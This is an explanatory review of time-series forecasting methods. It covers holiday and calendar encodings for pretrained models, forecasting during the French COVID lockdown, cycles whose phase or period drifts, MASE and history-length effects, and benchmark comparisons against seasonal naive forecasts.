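A pretrained model's input history is often too short to include the last occurrence of an annual holiday. In *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) gave four pretrained models a history of 8,192 hours, or about 49 weeks. They used nine hourly datasets to test different ways of encoding hours, weekdays and holidays as inputs.

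One method averages past values for each hour and day of the week, counting holidays as Sundays. This average can serve as a forecast by itself or as an extra input to a model. The table gives errors relative to the typical error from copying the value a week earlier, measured on the historical data.

| Method | Holidays | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the value from 168 hours earlier | 2.94 | 0.97 |
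| Average by hour and weekday | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| Chronos-2 without calendar inputs | 2.23 | 0.64 |
| Chronos-2 with the average as an input | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| TimesFM-3 without calendar inputs | 2.12 | 0.60 |
| TimesFM-3 with the average as an input | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Compared with copying, the plain average nearly halves the error on holidays but does worse on other days, probably because it gives equal weight to data from many months ago. With the extra input, TimesFM-3's error fell by 53 per cent on holidays and rose by 2 per cent on other days. The format of the input also matters. When Kreusel and colleagues gave another model, TiRex-2, the same information as 32 yes-or-no indicators, its holiday error rose from 2.16 to 2.26.

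*Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a university building. Extra inputs reduced the average error of TimesFM 3.0 on holidays from 34.4 to 24.8 kilowatt-hours, but raised its root mean squared error by 3.0 on workdays and 2.5 at weekends. The inputs included weather and past consumption as well as holiday information, so the holiday information may not account for the whole change.

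Holidays also disturb the forecast for the following day, because a lag of one day then uses the value from the holiday. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from Baden-Württemberg in Germany, where 6 January is a public holiday. The holiday input raised the forecast for 7 January, when people returned to work, but the low demand on 6 January lowered it, and the final forecast was too low.

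A model can capture such effects with more indicators, but it needs past examples to estimate the effect of each one. *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days* (2018) finds that demand on French holidays differs from demand on normal days in both shape and level. It also treats bridging days separately because demand on them is unusually low. Ten years of data contain only ten Christmases and fewer bridging days of any one kind.

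### When the shape changes but the period doesn't

In 2013, California's grid operator published a chart of electricity demand minus wind and solar output on 31 March of each year from 2012 to 2020, using projections for the later years. The midday level sank further each year, while the evening peak stayed high. Rooftop panels have a similar effect on metered demand, because their owners often use the power themselves. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) points out that this makes net consumption depend heavily on wind and sunshine.

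Solar panels change the daily pattern of electricity demand from the grid, but the period is still 24 hours, so a model can keep using a daily lag. The midday value from the same date last year will be too high if more people have installed panels since, and yesterday's value avoids most of that error. But midday demand also becomes harder to predict, because a cloudy day can follow a sunny one.

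A *periodically correlated* or *cyclostationary* process allows for this. Its mean and covariances change through the cycle and repeat after $T$ steps:

$$\mu(t+T) = \mu(t), \qquad C(t+T,\,s+T) = C(t,s)$$

Noon can then have a larger variance than midnight. If $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation at time $t$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two times of day, the best linear forecast from the latest value is

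$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = \mu_{t+h} + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{t+h}}{\sigma_t}\,(x_t - \mu_t)$$

Suppose electricity demand at ten in the morning has a mean of 30 GW and a standard deviation of 2 GW, demand at noon has a mean of 26 GW and a standard deviation of 4 GW, and the correlation between them is 0.9. On a cloudy morning, demand at ten is 33 GW, which is 3 GW above its mean. The forecast for noon is then 26 + 0.9 × (4/2) × 3 = 31.4 GW. A model that assumed the same variance all day would forecast 28.7 GW.

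*Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes* (Voyant, Banes and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to blend the latest value with the value at the same phase one cycle earlier. It calculates the blend from correlations that vary with the phase. On solar data from 68 stations, the blend was more accurate than repeating the latest value, particularly several hours ahead. That benchmark is easy to beat because sunlight changes a lot in a few hours, even under a clear sky.

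Estimating separate statistics for each phase also requires more data. A year of hourly readings contains 8,760 values but only 365 for noon. If the shape keeps changing, the older noon values soon become misleading, so the model must also give them less weight.

### Electricity demand in lockdown

France's lockdown began on 17 March 2020. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested how well models trained on data up to August 2019 forecast electricity demand during the lockdown. The main model used a separate equation for each half-hour of the day. Its inputs included demand one day and one week earlier, the temperature and the calendar.

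They kept the effects that the model had learned, $f(x_t)$, and let a set of multipliers $\theta_t$ change over time:

$$\hat{y}_t = \theta_t^\top f(x_t)$$

One version estimated the multipliers from past data, with weights that shrink exponentially as the data age. Another used a *Kalman filter*, which assumes that the multipliers change by a small random amount at each step and updates its estimates of them after every forecast error. A third version used the filter but allowed for a large change at the start of the lockdown. The table gives the average percentage errors.

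| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, fixed | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| ARIMA | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| Shorter memory | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, told of the break | 1.26 | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The fixed model's error more than tripled in the first month. From the second month, the filter given information about the break was within 0.4 percentage points of its earlier accuracy. Some of that recovery came from calmer conditions, since the fixed model's error fell too. All the methods except ARIMA used observed temperatures instead of forecast ones, so their errors would have been somewhat larger in practice.

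ARIMA was the least accurate of these methods throughout, but its error rose by only a third when the lockdown began. De Vilmarest and Goude explain that autoregressive models adapt by nature but can't capture the effect of the weather. When demand falls, the lagged values fall soon afterwards, and so do the forecasts.

Lagged values help less when their weights reflect the old routine. The main model had learned how demand usually changes from Sunday to Monday and from Friday to Saturday, but during lockdown every day resembled a Saturday. When Obst and colleagues retrained the model's weights on the first month of lockdown, the weight on the previous day's demand dropped most for Mondays and rose most for Saturdays. The weight on demand a week earlier also fell, because demand was declining from week to week.

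They also tried to learn from Italy, whose lockdown had begun a week earlier. On 16 and 17 March, applying the Italian changes to the French model gave a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 megawatts for the fixed model. By the last period, this version had the larger error (6.09 per cent) because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

A shorter memory usually makes forecasts somewhat less accurate while the pattern is stable. In the seasonal smoothing formula from earlier, a weight of $\alpha$ on the latest value gives a squared error of $2v/(2-\alpha)$ when the pattern is fixed and the noise has variance $v$. After a sudden lasting change, a share $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the resulting error remains after $n$ updates. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the squared error under a fixed pattern is only 5 per cent above the minimum, but removing 90 per cent of the error from a change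 takes 22 updates. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four updates are enough, but the squared error under a fixed pattern is 33 per cent above the minimum.

In the French test, the shorter memory slightly improved the forecasts even before the lockdown. Obst and colleagues had chosen its length using the last year of training data. Giving the filter the date of the break worked better still, but someone has to know that date. De Vilmarest and Goude later added a method that estimates from the data how fast the multipliers are changing, and they won a competition to forecast demand in early 2021.

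### Tracking a cycle that speeds up

A small change in cycle length causes a growing error. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POEM*, describe this with the phase of the cycle. If the usual speed is $\omega_0$ and the speed at time $t$ differs from it by $\delta\omega(t)$, the phase is

$$\varphi(t) = \omega_0 t + \int_0^t \delta\omega(\tau)\,d\tau$$

When a forecast assumes a fixed interval, its timing error is the sum of all the deviations from that interval so far. For example, a resting heart beats about once a second. If it speeds up by 10 per cent, then after five seconds it is half a beat ahead of a forecast that assumes one-second cycles. If the signal were a smooth wave, the forecast would by then have peaks where the real troughs are.

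The POEM model estimates the cycle's phase and speed in short overlapping windows of the history. It represents the series as points on a plane. If the cycle is running 30 degrees ahead, POEM rotates the points back by 30 degrees, forecasts the more regular series and then rotates the result forward again. It predicts future drift from past drift at similar times of the day or year.

POEM had the lowest or second-lowest error in 12 of 18 comparisons with eight other models. Without the rotation, its squared error rose from 0.422 to 0.451 on ETTh1 and from 0.301 to 0.399 on daily births in the United States. But the weekly cycle in births is always seven days long, so correcting a drifting cycle length can't fully explain why the rotation helped there. TimeMixer, which doesn't track phase, had a lower error than POEM on births, at 0.233.

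Tracking the phase still requires knowing the period. POEM needs a typical period in advance. *PAMod* (2026) adjusts the timing and size of a cycle, but it was most accurate on hourly electricity data when the user set the cycle to its true weekly length of 168 hours.

### Non-rigid periodicity

Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Oscillatory-State Alignment for Time Series Forecasting*, bring changes in size, timing and length into one definition. Let $P_0$ be the nominal period and $\phi(t)$ the actual phase. At each moment, the cycle has a state

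$$\xi(t) = \big(A(t),\ \delta(t),\ P(t)\big)$$

Here $A(t)$ is the height of the swings. The second term, $\delta(t) = \phi(t) - 2\pi t/P_0 - \phi_0$ with $\phi_0$ constant, is how far the cycle is ahead of schedule. The third, $P(t) = 2\pi/\phi'(t)$, is the current cycle length. A series has *non-rigid periodicity* if this state changes over time.

A change in a cycle's period also shifts its phase. If a cycle with a nominal period of 24 steps shortens to 20, its phase advances by 18 degrees per step instead of 15, so after 24 steps it is 72 degrees ahead of the nominal cycle. The definition of pseudo-periodicity sets no minimum amount of change, so almost any measured series with a cycle would qualify as pseudo-periodic.

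Song and colleagues' model, AOSNet, estimates the state with a *Hilbert transform*. You can't tell from a single value of a wave whether the wave is rising or falling. The transform adds a second wave, a quarter of a cycle behind the first, whose sign shows whether the first is rising or falling. For the wave $3\cos\theta$, the second wave is $3\sin\theta$. When the first equals 1.5, the second is 2.6 if the first is falling and −2.6 if it is rising. In both cases the height is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.6^2} = 3$, and the two numbers together give the phase. The change in phase from one step to the next gives the speed.

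AOSNet also learns a reference series $p$, as long as the history, for each variable. A small network compares the height, phase and speed of the history $x$ with those of the reference. It then chooses a number $g$ between 0 and 1 at every step and mixes the two:

$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-g_t)\,x_t + g_t\,p_t$$

If the observed value is 10, the reference is 6 and $g$ is 0.25, the corrected value is 9. A linear layer and an attention layer then each make a forecast from the corrected history, and AOSNet combines the two forecasts. In the trained model that Song and colleagues examined, about 90 per cent of the combined forecast came from the linear layer.

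The mixing formula combines values at the same position in the history, so its "alignment" can't move a late peak to an earlier step. The reference is also the same for every history, whether the history starts at midnight or noon, so a daily wave in the reference will line up with some histories and not others. The network can reduce $g$ when they don't line up, but it can't shift the reference.

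Song and colleagues tested AOSNet on artificial series with a nominal period of 24 steps and compared it with CycleNet and with TQNet, another model that learns a repeating pattern of fixed length. The table shows squared errors for forecasts 96 steps ahead, with CycleNet and TQNet set to the correct nominal period.

| What changes over time | AOSNet | TQNet | CycleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
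| Height | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| Timing | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| Height, timing and cycle length | 0.661 | 0.673 | 0.736 |

AOSNet has the lowest error in every row, including the first, where the cycle is perfectly regular, so some of its advantage must come from something other than handling irregular cycles. Song and colleagues write that its lead grows as the cycles become less rigid. Its absolute lead is largest in the last row, but its percentage lead is smallest there, at 2 per cent over TQNet and 10 per cent over CycleNet.

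The results on real data are also close. AOSNet's average squared error on Electricity was 0.159, against 0.164 for TQNet and 0.168 for CycleNet. On solar power it did worse than both, with an error of 0.222, against 0.198 for TQNet and 0.210 for CycleNet. On one of two records of cloud computing load, its error was 0.752, against 0.772 for TQNet, and on the other the two were almost equal. Removing the correction step raised AOSNet's error by 3 to 14 per cent on four datasets. On the weather data, leaving out the height raised the error by 3.4 per cent, while leaving out either the phase or the speed raised it by only 0.5 per cent.

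A changing cycle length may be the hardest part of the problem. All three models' errors were more than ten times as large when height, timing and cycle length changed together as when only height or only timing changed. Song and colleagues didn't test a series in which only the cycle length changed, so the larger errors may instead come from the combination of changes.

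## How much of a model's accuracy comes from repetition?

The usual way to judge a model on repetitive data is to compare it with the seasonal naive forecast, which copies the value from one period earlier. This comparison measures how much the model improves on copying, but not how much of its accuracy comes from repetition, because a model can also beat copying by making better use of the same repetition.

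### Scaling errors by the error of copying

The *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), which Martínez and Frías used to compare regression trees, scales a model's average error by that of copying within the history. For a history of $T$ values, a horizon of $H$ steps and a period of $m$ steps,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|x_{T+h}-\hat{x}_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|x_t-x_{t-m}|}$$

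The invented town has four readings a day, so $m = 4$. Every reading changed by 1 from the first day to the second, and the changes from the second to the third were 2, 1, 1 and 2. Copying the previous day's readings would therefore have been wrong by 10/8, or 1.25, on average.

Suppose the fourth day's readings are 3, 5, 8 and 4, and a model forecasts 5 for all of them. Its average error is 1.5, so its MASE is 1.2. Copying the third day (1, 6, 8, 5) gives an average error of 1 and a MASE of 0.8, so the model is less accurate than copying.

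With $m = 1$, the reference repeats the last value instead. The town's consecutive readings differed by 3.18 on average, so the MASE of the constant forecast drops to 0.47. That forecast ignores the time of day, yet it now appears to be twice as good as the reference.

The choice of $m$ can also make a model look worse. In the wandering series with $\phi = 0.95$, values typically change by 0.32 standard deviations over one step and 1.19 over 24 steps, so a model's MASE would be almost four times as high with $m = 1$ as with $m = 24$.

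Benchmarks often set $m$ from the sampling frequency alone. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting with extra context, uses the defaults of the software library GluonTS, which are 24 for hourly data but 1 for daily data. With $m = 1$, the "seasonal" forecast repeats the last value. If a weekday–weekend pattern accounts for 80 per cent of the variance of a daily series and independent noise accounts for the rest, copying the value from a week earlier has about half the typical error of repeating the last value when forecasting one day ahead. A model that only copied last week's values would therefore appear much more accurate than the benchmark's reference forecast.

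### Histories too short to hold a period

Many benchmark results come from models whose input is shorter than a full period. *Channel-Dependent State Space Model for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for periods using Fourier transforms, autocorrelation and tests of copying at different lags. The strongest period was 168 steps (a week) in Traffic and 288 steps (a day) in PEMS08, which has readings every five minutes from 170 sensors on Californian highways. The conventional input of 96 steps covers four days of Traffic but only eight hours of PEMS08. A model that uses this input to forecast the next eight hours of PEMS08 therefore doesn't have the previous day's values for those hours.

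The table shows how much this matters for DLinear, the simple linear model. It gives the model's mean squared error averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 hours. The first two rows come from the earlier comparisons with CycleNet. The last is from *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, where Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) used validation data to choose the best of five history lengths for each task.

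| History | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 0.212 | 0.625 |
| 336 hours (two weeks) | 0.167 | 0.434 |
| Best of five lengths, up to 720 hours | 0.162 | 0.426 |

Extending the history from four days to two weeks reduced the error by 21 per cent on Electricity and 31 per cent on Traffic. Allowing still longer histories reduced it by only another 2 or 3 per cent, and some of that may come from differences in training. With a longer history, DLinear also matches the Traffic score that iTransformer achieved with 96 hours of history (0.428), although iTransformer might improve with more history too.

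A longer history contains more data of every kind, so these figures don't prove that the weekly period is responsible. ETTh1 and ETTm1 offer a better test because they record the same electrical transformer, but a day is 24 steps in ETTh1 and 96 in ETTm1. *MFRS* (2025) reports that shortening the history made DLinear and PatchTST much worse on ETTm1 but only slightly worse on ETTh1. CycleNet, which stores the daily cycle in its parameters, got worse only gradually on ETTm1. The number of periods in the history therefore seems to matter more than the number of steps.

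Abdelmalak and colleagues found a similar pattern. The best history length was about 96 steps for the hourly transformer data but over 336 steps for the 15-minute data, roughly four days in both cases. Models that forecast each series separately did best with 96 steps only 11 per cent of the time.

Other models also benefit from more history, up to a point. In *TA-SparseMG* (2026), lengthening the history from 96 to 720 steps cut the average squared error on six datasets from 0.354 to 0.287. *EMAformer* (2025) finds smaller gains beyond 336 steps on Electricity and Traffic. In *LETS Forecast* (2025), errors on two transformer datasets and on exchange rates fell until the history reached about 512 steps and then rose, which the paper attributes to old data that no longer resemble recent data. *Beyond MSE* (2025) reports that exchange rates and influenza records are especially sensitive to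 the length of the history, so it has to be chosen case by case. Models built for images, which *From Images to Signals* (2025) applies to time series, make little use of history beyond about 1,000 steps.

How much accuracy a pretrained model loses with a short history depends on the sampling frequency. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) limited its model to the latest 64 values of each series. The model's error rose by 42 per cent on hourly data but by only 3.7 per cent on daily and slower data. Sixty-four hourly values cover less than three days, so they don't include a full week, while 64 daily values cover nine full weeks. On a record of Covid deaths, the short history reduced the error by 22 per cent, because the early pandemic was a poor guide to what came later.

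A model's accuracy can depend more on data from a weaker period than on data from the strongest one. The traffic model in *SIMBAD* (2026) receives data from both a day and a week earlier. On PEMS08, removing the weekly data raised the average absolute error from 12.58 to 14.55, while removing the daily data raised it only to 12.95. The value from a week earlier matches both the time of day and the weekday, so it can largely replace the value from a day earlier, which matches only the time of day. Removing both would give a better estimate of how much the model depends on repetition.

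Models need far longer histories to use yearly patterns. *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) gives the example of peak winter demand, which may depend on what happened the previous winter. A year of hourly data has 8,760 values, so attention between every pair would require about 77 million scores.

### How far do current models beat copying?

GIFT-Eval, a widely used public benchmark, has 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets, with sampling intervals from seconds to years. Scores vary a lot between tasks. The small pretrained model in *Reverso* (2026) has a MASE of 0.56 for short forecasts of Seattle traffic and 1.36 for long forecasts of hourly transformer data. MASE divides the forecast's average error by the average error of copying values one period ahead in the history. A long forecast is harder than copying one period ahead, so a MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily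 mean that copying would have done better over the same forecast.

For its overall ranking, GIFT-Eval therefore divides each model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same task and takes the geometric mean of these ratios. The table gives the results that Meyer and colleagues published in September 2026. TIME is a newer benchmark with 50 other datasets from 2020 to 2025.

| Model | GIFT-Eval | TIME |
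|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 | 0.667 | 0.640 |
| t0-beta | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Toto-2.0 (largest version) | 0.696 | 0.642 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 0.662 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Sundial | 0.750 | 0.758 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The best model's error is a third lower than the error from copying past values. Meyer and colleagues write that pretrained models systematically outperform statistical methods, but they leave statistical methods out of their tables.

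A model can score about 0.7, roughly as well as Toto or Chronos-2, by learning only the repeating pattern. If a series is a fixed pattern plus independent noise, copying has twice the squared error of a model that knows the pattern, as the discussion of unnecessary differencing showed. That model therefore has $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, of copying's typical error. A model that always forecasts the mean also scores 0.71 if the series is pure noise. A low score relative to the seasonal naive forecast therefore doesn't show whether repetition helped. Comparing the model with forecasts of the mean and the last value as well would help to separate these cases.

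Real series are rarely this simple. On ordinary days in the hourly datasets of Kreusel and colleagues, TimesFM-3's error was little more than half that of a forecast that averaged past values by hour and weekday. The model must have done more than repeat an average pattern, perhaps by adjusting the pattern to the latest level of the series.

Forecasts of electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria give an idea of how much other information can add to a model's accuracy. Meyer and colleagues forecast demand for 62 days at the end of 2024, one day at a time, using about eleven months of history.

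| Method | Inputs besides past demand | Average error (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the previous day | None | 615 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | None | 454 |
| Moirai-2.0 (small) | None | 433 |
| Chronos-2 | Temperature and holidays | 324 |

The two models that used only past demand reduced the error of copying by 26 and 30 per cent. Chronos-2, which had extra inputs, reduced it by 47 per cent, but it is also a different model, so the inputs may not explain the whole gap. Those inputs included the actual temperatures for the day it was forecasting, whereas a real forecaster would have only a weather forecast. With three weeks of history instead of eleven months, Chronos-2's error was 349 megawatts, so most of its advantage over copying didn't require a long record.

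### Can we tell in advance which series are predictable?

Some series are hard to forecast with any model. In *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting*, Feistel, Domagk and colleagues (2026) studied 2,807 weekly series from the German transmission grid. The series measure things like voltage flicker and *harmonics* (unwanted waves at multiples of the grid's frequency). Many have a yearly pattern. Each model received 105 weeks of data and forecast the next 36.

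Copying the value from the same week of the previous year gave an average error of 18.83 per cent, relative to the average of the forecast and the actual value (sMAPE). The best of the seven other methods copied only the estimated seasonal pattern and forecast the rest with ARIMA. It was more accurate than copying the previous year's values on 72 per cent of the series, but its average error was only slightly lower, at 17.63 per cent. Five of the seven had a higher average error than copying the previous year's values. Two years of data contain only two yearly cycles, which is very little for estimating a pattern.

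Feistel and colleagues then looked for features of the training data that predict the error, and found two that worked well. *SVD entropy* is low when one basic shape accounts for nearly all runs of three consecutive weeks. The *crest factor* is the largest value divided by the root mean square, so it is high for a series with spikes. Their rank correlations with sMAPE were at least 0.76 and 0.68, respectively. When SVD entropy was above 0.3, the estimated chance of an error above 25 per cent was over 80 per cent.

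Neither feature measures periodicity, though. A run of three weeks can't reveal a yearly cycle, and the crest factor would be the same if the weeks were in random order. Spectral entropy comes closer because it is low when a few waves account for most of the variance, but it wasn't one of the two best predictors.

Both features also had only weak correlations with MASE, probably because they partly measure the size of the fluctuations relative to the level of the series. An error of 1 gives an sMAPE of about 1 per cent if the values are near 100, but about 20 per cent if they are near 5. Adding a constant to the whole series changes sMAPE but not MASE. A feature can therefore predict sMAPE well without showing whether the pattern repeats.

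Seasonal strength is a more direct measure of repetition. On TIME, every model that Meyer and colleagues compared beat copying by a wider margin on strongly seasonal series than on weakly seasonal ones. Strong seasonality apparently helps these models even more than it helps copying.

No feature of past data can be used to predict a change that hasn't happened yet. Judged by both features, one of the power-quality series looked easy to forecast, but its behaviour changed after the training period and the error was 101 per cent. In another series, a heat and power plant switched on and off according to market prices, causing sudden jumps that no model forecast well.

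### Do periodic benchmarks reward anything else?

Researchers disagree about whether good scores on periodic datasets show progress. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that a small, fixed set of datasets may favour models that specialise in them. Abdelmalak and colleagues also consider the patterns in the standard datasets too simple. The selection of datasets can also narrow over time. Wu and colleagues leave out the weather, influenza and exchange-rate datasets because of problems such as low predictability and too few samples. These reasons are sensible, but all seven standard datasets they keep have daily or weekly cycles.

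If accuracy on these datasets depended only on using fixed lags, a linear model with enough history should do about as well as any other model. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested six of the seven datasets. The table compares DLinear with PatchTST, which had the best average rank in their tests.

| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | DLinear's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.423 | 0.422 | 0.2% |
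| ETTm1 | 0.359 | 0.356 | 1% |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.159 | 2% |
| Traffic | 0.426 | 0.388 | 10% |
| ETTm2 | 0.289 | 0.258 | 12% |
| ETTh2 | 0.507 | 0.365 | 39% |

The critics are largely right about the first three datasets, where a weighted sum of past values is almost as accurate as a Transformer, but they are wrong about ETTh2. Wu and colleagues found that the averages of its most affected variables shifted by about 1.5 standard deviations between the training and validation data, compared with 0.5 on ETTh1. PatchTST rescales each history by its own mean and spread, and DLinear doesn't, so models that cope with changes in level probably do better on ETTh2. DLinear also came last on five of six simulated chaotic systems, which repeat without a fixed period.

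GIFT-Eval is more varied, but familiar components can still do well on it. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites code to improve the code's score. Its forecasting programs beat every entry on the May 2025 leaderboard. When it had to write a single program for all the datasets, it produced one that forecasts a level, a trend, a seasonal pattern and the effects of dates, and then corrects the remaining error. Prophet has much the same parts, apart from the final correction. The system searched for code that scored well on this particular benchmark, so its success also supports the concern about specialisation.

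The argument for periodic benchmarks is that most users need to forecast daily, weekly and yearly patterns. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto partly agree, because they include seasonal consistency in what a good forecast should preserve. Results from fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks, support this view for the typical task. On 30 tasks where some outside information was known in advance, Meyer and colleagues' smaller model had an error 36.7 per cent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's when the model used only the history. Adding the outside information increased the reduction to 43.0 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the history.

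Some tasks differed greatly from the average. Adding forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output halved the model's error on German electricity prices. Adding data on promotions, holidays and opening days cut its error on drugstore sales by 43 per cent. But the extra inputs made the forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks. A benchmark that supplies only past values can't test whether a model uses such information well.

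Lower error doesn't always make a forecast more useful. The company Macrocosm tested forecasts of Texas electricity prices for Meyer and colleagues. Forecasts that repeated the latest complete day of prices had an average error of $23.57 per megawatt-hour, compared with $15.22 for the pretrained model TiRex-2. In simulated trading, though, trading on the repeated prices earned $14.1 million, compared with $11.2 million for TiRex-2. Macrocosm picked the best trading rule for each forecast after seeing the results, so the profits are only a rough guide.
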